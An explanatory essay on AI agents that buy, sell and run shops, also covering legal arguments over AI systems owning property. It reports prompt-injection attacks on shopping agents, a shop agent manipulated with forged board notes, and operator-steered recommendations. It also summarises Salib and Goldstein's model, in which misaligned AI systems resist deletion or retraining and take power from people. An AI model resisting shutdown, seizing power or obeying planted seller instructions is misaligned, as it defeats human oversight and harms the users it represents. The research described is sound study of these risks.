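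A company that runs a closed platform can remove fraudulent sellers, make good ones easier to find and compensate users when an agent makes a mistake. But a seller who can reach customers only through that company has to accept its fees. Meta took this closed approach in March 2025, when it gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free agents to deal with customers. Only people on Meta's own platforms could use the agents.

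An open web needs rival companies to agree on standards, and it needs some way to find good sellers among millions. If one or two search services came to dominate, they could sell rankings too. Openness would let users avoid a biased agent, but any particular agent could still put other interests ahead of its user's.

Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, which defines how a consumer's agent deals with a business's agent. If competitors' agents can use it on equal terms, the protocol could make the open version more likely. It could also give Meta more influence over which sellers people find. Meta's finance chief expects adoption to be uneven because some businesses don't want to give up their relationships with customers. Amazon has gone further and sued Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon's site.

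### When competition protects the user

Optimists reply that steering is bad for business. In the earlier example, the owner earns $3 more by recommending B. Suppose the owner would earn $60 in future profits from the user, who will leave if she finds out. Steering then pays only if the chance of losing her is below 5 percent. A company with loyal, valuable customers has a lot to lose, and its competitors have a reason to tell those customers about the steering.

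She has to notice the loss first, which can be difficult because product B still leaves her $8 better off. To know that she lost $2, she would have to find product A herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid. The loss is easiest to notice with identical goods, such as the same printer cartridge at two prices, and much harder to notice with hotels. Similarly, the estate agents that Levitt and Syverson studied cost their clients least where the houses were nearly identical.

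Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between how often an assistant recommends a product with and without the commercial intervention. If a hotel comes up in 20 percent of answers without payment and 35 percent with it, the influence is 15 percentage points. The company can measure this by running both versions, but a user can't because she sees only one answer. Qiu and Mei add that influence gets harder to detect as companies move from naming products to framing the alternatives, prompting actions and shaping long-term preferences. Operators can steer existing models. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an experiment in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their operator nudged them.

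OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. Trust would hold steady if ads don't influence the answers or if users were being steered and hadn't noticed, so it is a poor test of whether reputation keeps a company honest.

A user who does notice the steering must also be able to switch agents. Rothschild and colleagues give the example of a woman who stays with her tax preparer because she doesn't want to explain her finances again. Her agent could explain them to a new one in seconds, so tax preparers would have to compete harder for her. But the agent would then hold her history, tastes and passwords, and she might be as reluctant to replace it as she was to replace the tax preparer. Competition between agents would work better if she could take that information with her.

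Paying for an ad-free plan helps some people, but the company can charge them more for it by putting ads in its cheaper plan. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a company without competitors that offers both plans. For example, suppose the ad-free plan is worth $30 a month to a user, and a cheaper plan that costs $10 is worth $18 to her. She would gain $8 from the cheaper plan, so the company can charge at most $22 for the ad-free plan before she switches. If ads reduce the cheaper plan's value to her to $15, she would gain only $5 from it, and the company can charge her $25 for the ad-free plan, $3 more for the same service.

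Ji and colleagues don't think a ban on advertising would be best for everyone, because ads can pay for a useful service for people who would otherwise get none. In some cases, users as a group do best with a moderate limit on ads. Competition should make it harder for a company to raise the price of its ad-free plan, since users could switch to a rival's.

A subscription also removes only the incentives that the company agrees to give up. Meta sells Muse subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month but still plans to charge businesses for sales. Anthropic's promise covers influence on answers as well as visible ads, but users can check only the part about ads for themselves. A change in how Claude ranks hotels could go unnoticed for years.

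## The dispute over AI agents owning resources

Meta plans to keep the fees that Muse earns from sellers, and nobody suggests that Muse should keep them. But some legal scholars think that more advanced agents should own money, because an agent with something to lose would have a reason to avoid conflict. Others fear that people will lose influence as agents take over more of the economy, even if the agents never own money.

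### Accounts, keys and companies

When an agent spends from an account in its principal's name, the principal can lock it out by changing a password. But anyone who knows a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a secret number, can spend what is in the wallet. If an agent had the only copy of the key, nobody else could move the tokens, even if a court ordered their return. Such sole control is hard to arrange, because whoever operates the computer the agent runs on can usually copy the key. Special hardware can hide the key from the operator, but the operator can still turn the computer off.

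Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that US company law already allows software to run a company. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners (its "members") can write most of its rules themselves. A person sets up an LLC as its only member, writes into its operating agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns. If the company survives, the program controls a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue. The property belongs to the company rather than the program, and the company has no human owner. Some state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a few months. Bayern suggested ways around this, such as two companies that own each other, though a judge might still refuse to accept the arrangement.

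Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In a 2018 article, *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki warned that companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage in crime and terrorism. American states mostly didn't know who controlled the companies they registered, so one without a human controller could pass for an ordinary company. It could also move its registration elsewhere, so a ban in one state or country would do little to stop it.

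*How to Count AIs* (2026) would bring such companies into the open by creating a special legal form for them, the "A-corp".

### Who owned Truth Terminal's tokens

In 2024 Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the developer Andy Ayrey, seemed to get rich. It writes its own posts on the social network X, but Ayrey approved them before they appeared, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*.

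That summer the bot wrote that it could use some money for things including its own processor, and shared a Bitcoin address. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000, which he later described as a research grant to the bot "and its creator". DL News reports that Ayrey confirmed setting up the wallet. In October someone launched a memecoin called GOAT, based on the bot's jokes, and sent nearly two million tokens to another wallet linked to the bot. Blockworks reported that less than two weeks later, all GOAT tokens together had a market value of over $800 million. With about a billion tokens in existence, the bot's share was worth roughly $1.5 million on paper.

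But the bot could not legally own any of it. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said at the time that he managed the wallet himself and would pass it to a trust or something similar. He promised not to touch its tokens until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them. In early 2025 he set up a foundation to hold the wallets and the bot's intellectual property. In a statement carried by Coinlive, he called this temporary "guardianship" or "custody" and said he eventually wanted Truth Terminal to be a sovereign, independent entity.

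So people who thought they were giving tokens to a chatbot were giving them to whoever controlled its wallet, first Ayrey and then a foundation that needs people to run it. Ayrey also decided what to sell. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, reports that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin privately, on condition that the buyer held them responsibly. Truth Terminal attracted a fortune, but it is poor evidence that software can manage one alone.

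### American states close the door

Several US states have passed or considered laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where lawmakers have introduced such bills since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Tennessee's governor signed one in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Idaho's law predates ChatGPT, and its supporters were mainly worried about legal rights for rivers and animals, much more than about AI.

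Newer bills target AI directly. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would rule out "any form of legal personhood" for AI systems. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator proposed a law in September that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability.

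Some sponsors have religious reasons. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes a more practical worry, that if an AI system were a person, the company that built it might blame the system for any harm and pay nothing.

These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. The laws already in force also don't address whether something that isn't a person may run a company, so they don't rule out Bayern's idea. Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill was still in committee in March 2026.

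*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of personhood that these bills treat as one. The first is fictional personhood, which a legislature can grant for convenience, as it does to companies, without implying that they have feelings. The second, a legal identity like a human being's, is a much bigger step. AI Frontiers prefers narrower bans, such as on AI systems voting or having bank accounts, that still allow a limited status making an AI system legally responsible for harm.

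### Why two scholars want AI systems to own things

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the best-known case for giving AI systems property rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings. They expect companies to build systems that are about as capable as people, can plan, and are "misaligned", meaning they pursue goals people don't want.

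The law lets an owner delete or retrain an AI system at any time. The owner will want to do so if the system shares only 40 percent of the owner's goals, because a replacement that shares 80 percent would be worth much more. A system that plans ahead would therefore try to prevent its deletion. Since police and governments would side with the owner, the system would have a reason to disable everyone else too.

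Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between people and AI systems as a game in which each side can attack the other. People attack by shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or totally controlling them, and the AI systems attack by permanently taking power away from people.

| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
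| **AI systems leave people alone** | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people hold back, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Other numbers would give the same result as long as their order stayed the same.

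Threatening AI systems with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect the worst. A right not to be deleted helps only sometimes. Suppose owners have to keep a system running but can still make it work for them, and this gives the system 1,500 and people 3,500. Both prefer that to war. But the system will fight unless it gets more than 1,000, and people would rather leave it alone unless they get more than 3,000. If a successful surprise attack brought in only 3,999 instead of 5,000, the total would be too small to meet both conditions. People would also be tempted to take the right away again, since whatever it gives the AI systems comes out of people's share.

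Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Suppose each side gains 3 if both deliver. Without a court, either could get 5 by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back, so neither would risk the deal. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, cheating brings in only 2, so both deliver.

The two sides couldn't sign a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce a contract for a single vaccine. The AI system would also need property rights, or its owner could seize whatever it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. Companies can already make contracts, own property and sue.

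In the full game, the two sides can trade repeatedly until one of them attacks. A surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000 once. Each trade gives each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, which is more than a surprise attack gives.

### Where the result breaks down

Even in this version, each side should attack if it expects the other to, since 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would help here too, by showing that people intend to trade.

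They leave out discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discounting is very mild. If each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, which is less than striking first pays. The discount has to stay below 0.06 percent per trade for trading to pay more. A small chance of the other side attacking at each trade lowers the value of trading in a similar way.

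The result also depends on neither side knowing when the game will end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Suppose both sides knew that trade would stop after the 10,000th deal. At the last deal, each would do better to attack and take 5,000 than to trade for 3. Expecting this, each would attack one deal earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every deal before that, back to the first. So peace could collapse early if AI systems could predict when they would stop needing people.

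Salib and Goldstein think AI systems could keep trading with humans for much longer than most people expect, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she hires a slower accountant for $300. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the work better, so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

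This depends on what is scarce. People need energy to live, but not chips. If electricity were the scarce resource, feeding and housing a worker would use power that the AI system could use itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that the system would then do better to take the power and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also shows only that trading is better than not trading. The argument that it is better than stealing is based on what war destroys. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect an average of 40 percent from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40 percent.

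But the split depends on how likely each side is to win a war. Suppose the AI systems had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 percent of resources. The AI systems could expect 93.1 percent from fighting, and people 4.9 percent. A peaceful deal could still leave both sides better off, but people would get at most 6.9 percent of all resources. If the AI systems were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, no deal could leave both sides better off, and Salib and Goldstein say that giving AI systems rights would not save anyone.

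Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes war less likely. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. An older review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But these studies are all about humans, and neither side in them was about to stop needing the other. Europe's great powers also traded heavily before the First World War, which Salib and Goldstein themselves mention as a possible case of a country attacking before a rival grew too strong.

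Owning property could make an AI system so powerful that it no longer needs peace with humans. Salib and Goldstein would therefore bar AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would also deny AI systems the right to privacy and the right to copy themselves. Penalties would depend on how much power a system could gain from a violation, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. These restrictions and penalties work only while courts can seize an AI system's assets, so lawmakers would have to act before a system became too powerful.

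*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, proposing that an AI system should own the computers it runs on and its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and that nobody should be able to take them away. This would be hard to reconcile with Salib and Goldstein's idea that regulators might demand a copy of the weights.

Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if AI systems had no rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights can't make war more likely, because in their model war is almost certain anyway. People who expect training and monitoring to keep AI systems under control will reject that premise, and will see property rights as giving resources to systems that weren't much of a threat. Salib and Goldstein answer that if just having some money would make a system dangerous, it was never reliably under control.

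### Losing influence without a fight

People could also end up with very little even if no AI system threatened anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army. As AI takes over more of these roles, the institutions will have less reason to give people what they want.

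People influence what the economy produces largely by spending their wages. Companies make coffee because people have money to spend on it, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and workers' pay had stayed at around 60 percent of output for over a century when Kulveit and colleagues wrote.

Suppose an economy spends $100, of which households spend $70. They earn $60 of that in wages and $10 from shares. Agents then replace most workers, so wages fall to $10, while income from shares doubles to $20. Households now spend $30. Companies that rely on agents to make their decisions spend the other $70 on chips, electricity and each other's services. Human shareholders still own all of these companies, and no agent owns anything. But the companies' $70 will influence a landowner choosing between a coffee farm and a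 data centre more than the households' $30 will.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies whose managers insist on approving everything their agents buy to lose to faster competitors. They mention that some AI systems might one day effectively own themselves, but their argument doesn't depend on this, because an agent that decides how to spend a company's money affects what the economy produces whether or not it owns the money.

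Governments face a similar change. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to listen to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government that relies on taxes from AI companies. Rulers have also needed soldiers and police, who can refuse an order, and automated forces would remove that check.

Their argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, so a harmful belief depends less on its followers' survival. AI systems can also offer unlimited patience and affection, which people often can't get from each other.

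The economic and cultural changes can reinforce each other without anyone planning it. A company that sells AI companions can spend some of its profits on advertising that makes such relationships seem normal, and on lobbying against rules that would restrict them. More people then buy companions, and the company has more money for advertising and lobbying. If those people also get their news and advice from its products, they may be less likely to organise against the automation of their own jobs. As wages fall, a cheap companion becomes more attractive than an evening out or a human therapist. The tobacco industry similarly used its profits for decades to influence public opinion and the law.

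In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than today but have little say in how the economy develops. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford the basics.

### Objections and replies

The argument is a chain of plausible steps, and critics have attacked several of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. The objection is fair, because millions of people who had lost their jobs might vote to stop that progress, and companies might invest less if their customers ran out of money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would keep progress going, because any country or company that slows down risks falling behind. This is less convincing if the leading countries agree to slow down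 together.

Many people reply that one institution can correct another. If wages collapse, for example, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit argued in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that each such reply is reasonable on its own but moves the problem somewhere else. People living on government payments would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes and had new power over them, because it could cut the payments.

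*How to Count AIs* is more hopeful about taxes. It suggests that taxes might discourage work less among AI systems than among people, because AI systems may have no use for leisure. It also points out that people would keep the vote. That is an important difference from many oil states, where citizens never had much of a vote. Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and still is. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would mean as much if politicians relied on AI systems to write and interpret laws.

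People could also live on income from shares instead of wages, as the households in the example partly do. That would protect their incomes if everyone owned enough shares, which most people don't today. It would protect their influence less if shareholders left the decisions to agents.

Another objection is that a good enough personal AI would solve the problem. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares it to getting prosthetic legs rather than being carried around. An AI that worked as an extension of its user would make the user more capable instead of replacing them. Another commenter notes that Kulveit and colleagues disagree, because they think people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. For example, if every shop owner uses an agent to replace the staff, each owner gets what she wanted, but together they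 remove the wages that their customers lived on.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents alone. If so, power would first move from some people to others, which is a more familiar problem. Society would also have more time to act, because the people in those teams would still earn wages, pay taxes and be able to refuse an order.

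Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome they fear. They suggest starting with measurement, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. A law that bars AI systems from owning property would not reduce either number, because the agents could still spend their companies' money.

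## Do agents buy and bargain well for the people they represent?

Agents already spend other people's money, and the optimistic view of agent markets depends on how well they do it. An agent can fail by choosing the wrong thing or by paying too much. Researchers have tested for both failures, mostly in simulations and once with real belongings.

### A market for colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each spent under ten minutes telling the company's AI model, Claude, what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for an agent and gave it $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the office chat system without checking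 with the people they represented.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but the employees learned this only after a survey. They then exchanged the goods. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. People rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

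Agents can carry out ordinary trades from start to finish. Project Deal can't show whether its agents did better than the employees would have, because none of them bargained for themselves.

### Stronger agents get better prices

People represented by Opus closed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and for $38 when Haiku was.

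These differences are 12 to 13 percent of the average price, $20.05. They are more than a fifth of the median price, $12, but the average is a fairer comparison because expensive items can pull up an average difference in dollars. Anthropic adds that the differences may be slightly overestimated if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals.

The two extra deals are harder to interpret. The four markets produced 782 deals, with 186 in the real one and an average of 199 in the three that didn't count. There is no sign that weaker agents reduced trade overall. Opus agents may have won deals that would otherwise have gone to Haiku agents.

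The sample was also unusual. All 69 people were volunteers who worked for an AI company, and they traded mostly cheap things with colleagues, using money Anthropic had given them. Strangers trading with their own money might instruct their agents quite differently, and some would try to cheat.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they simulated haggling over electronics, vehicles and houses with nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both sides knew the retail price, and the seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost. When a weak agent sold to a strong one, the seller took in 7 to 14 percent less than when both sides had the strong agent. When a weak agent bought from a strong one, the buyer paid only 1 to 2 percent more.

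The retail price probably explains why buyers lost so little. Two strong agents settled about 6 percent below it, so a buyer whose agent got no discount could lose only about 6 percent, while a weak seller's agent could accept a much lower price. In Project Deal, nobody could look up a retail price for items like a broken bike, which may be why buyers and sellers there lost about equally.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the buyer's budget. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, and was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest. Part of that difference arises because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can buy only at a discount. But some agents with generous budgets told the seller what they could spend and then paid more than the retail price, which is clearer evidence that a large budget can weaken an agent's bargaining. The traveller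 with a $1,500 limit might therefore do better to enforce it through her payment provider and give her agent a lower figure.

### Who would notice?

After the trading, Anthropic showed the employees their results from all four markets, without revealing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

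Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. This is less well supported than the price gap. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus's results for the preference to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. But these employees were better placed to notice a difference than ordinary users, because they could compare four sets of results side by side, while someone with one agent sees only one price.

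### Do instructions matter?

Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining gap could easily have been chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which could also have been chance.

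Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, found almost the opposite. They asked people to write one strategy for an agent buying a used Toyota and another for an agent selling it. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide, or nothing if they failed to agree. Everyone had the same goal, because a bigger share meant a bigger bonus, and could test their strategies as often as they liked.

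According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, differences between people's instructions explained 63 percent of the variation in their agents' results. Switching to a better model changed little. People who haggled for themselves mostly split the money evenly. The agents' results varied at least as much as theirs. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warns that it could become a new source of inequality.

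*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o mini, so only their instructions differed. They held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. Agents with friendly instructions reached more deals but got worse terms, while those with dominant instructions got better terms. The best all-round agent was instructed to prepare first by working out its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked above about 93 percent of entries on how much it won for itself.

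These results are compatible with Project Deal. Anthropic tested only whether an aggressive manner helped, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that friendliness brings more deals and toughness brings better ones, so the effects of manner can cancel out. Other instructions did matter in Project Deal. For example, people who gave their agents higher asking prices got more money for what they sold.

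Claude also wrote everyone's instructions from the same kind of interview, so people's own skill at writing instructions had little chance to matter. If that is the reason, a good interview could protect people who lack machine fluency.

Project Deal was too small to measure precisely how instructions affected prices. A calculation from Anthropic's published figures suggests that buyers whose agents had aggressive instructions could have paid anywhere from about $3 less to about $4 more than other buyers. Using Opus saved buyers $2.45, which is within that range, so the data can't show that the model mattered more to buyers than their instructions did.

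Wording may not stay important. Bronevetsky's notes suggest that people will get more similar results as developers train agents to negotiate, because an agent would then need to know only its user's main aims.

### Choosing from a page of products

Most shopping involves no haggling, so the agent just picks something from a page. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test what affects that choice. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to pick one that would suit a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each.

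They assumed that the agent gives every product a score, *U*, which depends on those features. The probability that it picks product *j* is then

P(j) = exp(U(j)) / [exp(U(1)) + … + exp(U(8))]

Adding an amount *b* to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(*b*). For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick", which marks a product the shop recommends, adds 1.06, multiplying the odds by about 2.9. This raises a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) to 24 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other changes, again starting from 10 percent.

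| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Add "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Raise rating by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Cut price by a tenth | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Add "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

A seller would gain far more from a place in the top row than from a 10 percent price cut. This is bad for buyers, because they can learn nothing about a product from its position on the page unless the shop ranks products honestly.

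Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias, and the bias remained when they read a plain list instead of a web page. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick". The agents in the main experiment had no information about what their user wanted, so real users who explain their needs should get better choices than the table shows.

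The agents slightly avoided sponsored products, which is some protection against advertising. But a shop could still sell influence over visiting agents by selling its "Overall Pick" label. Sellers can also reword their product descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI model do this for one product, that product's share of sales rose clearly in a quarter of cases, by as much as 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover. There was no clear effect in the rest.

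People also favour the top of the page and trust a shop's recommendations. Allouah and colleagues didn't test human shoppers, so their results show that agents have biases, but not that they choose worse than people.

### More options, worse choices

In Microsoft's simulated Magentic Marketplace, agents also search and converse. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 invented restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches, messages restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. The order is worth twice its usual price to her if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If flautas usually cost $11, she gains $12 by paying $10 at the right place, and loses $9 by paying $9 at a restaurant with no outdoor seating.

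Microsoft tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. When the agents had to do their own searching, the commercial models did better than a simple rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When Microsoft gave them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. So the better agents could question a few good candidates and choose sensibly between them, but they were much worse at finding those candidates.

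In Microsoft's experiment, agents made worse choices when they were given longer lists of search results. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more time to think.) Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its results still didn't improve. These agents therefore didn't provide the benefit that optimists expect from considering far more options than a person would.

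Their habit of taking the first offer is probably part of the reason. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time. They chose the third at most about 13 percent of the time in the cases Microsoft describes. Taking the first acceptable offer saves time and does no harm if the others are no better. But an agent that sees 100 results is more likely to contact poor matches, and one of them may answer first.

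A marketplace could collect offers for a minute and deliver them together. Agents might then favour the offer at the top, as they did in Allouah and colleagues' shop. But the better models in Microsoft's experiment showed almost no such bias when choosing among three identical businesses in a list.

### Sellers who try to trick the agent

A dishonest seller can lie to an agent much as it would to a person. It can also use prompt injection, planting text where an agent will read it so that the agent obeys the seller instead of the person it represents.

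Microsoft tested two ways that restaurants might manipulate agents buying on customers' behalf. Some restaurants added fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at their competitors. Others used prompt injection, inserting text that looked like an official instruction to choose them or an emergency alert telling agents not to contact anyone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the fake emergency sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two of the small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the cheating restaurant.

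These were fairly crude attacks that Microsoft wrote in advance. A real fraudster could keep trying new versions on the same model until one worked, and then use it on everyone whose agent ran on that model.

Prompt injection can also reveal what a buyer is willing to pay. In the MIT competition, the entry that won the most for itself got other agents to disclose their bargaining positions, then answered any worse offer by asking how it was supposed to accept that. Its counterparts rated it among the worst 4 percent of entries. The judges counted those ratings, so it lost the overall prize. A seller who never expects to meet the same buyer again would care much less about being disliked.

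### What running a shop adds

Running a shop gives an agent more chances to lose money than making a single purchase does, because the agent can repeat a mistake for months and its customers can learn its weaknesses.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. It found suppliers for unusual requests and resisted attempts to order harmful things. But it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sold for $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send money to an account it had made up. An employee questioned its staff discount, given that 99 percent of its customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

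In Anthropic's second report on the shop, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 and did better, with loss-making weeks mostly disappearing. Anthropic had also given the agent a customer database, shown it what each item cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes, but because it changed the models and the tools together, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from smarter models.

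Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline on the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many of the same weaknesses.

The shop was still easy to exploit. An employee had to stop its agents from signing a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that when Anthropic let nearly 70 journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* try the shop, they twice persuaded its agent to cut all prices to zero, the second time with forged notes from a board meeting. The agent also ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which were given away, and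 ended more than $1,000 in the red.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, then opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna interviewed and hired staff, but mixed up their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that one of these orders was for candles.

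*When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* reports that the shop's early revenue was only $2,000. It quotes Backlund, one of the founders, who thought Luna could do each task individually but might lack "a strategic element". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs' experiment had grown by June to include several shops and cafes. This growth shows that someone will pay for more of these experiments, but it is weak evidence that the shops make money.

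### Which failures have faded

Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is the newest model in any of the bargaining and shopping tests above, and nobody seems to have published results for late-2026 models on the same tests. The best guide to current agents is therefore how much the older models improved from one generation to the next.

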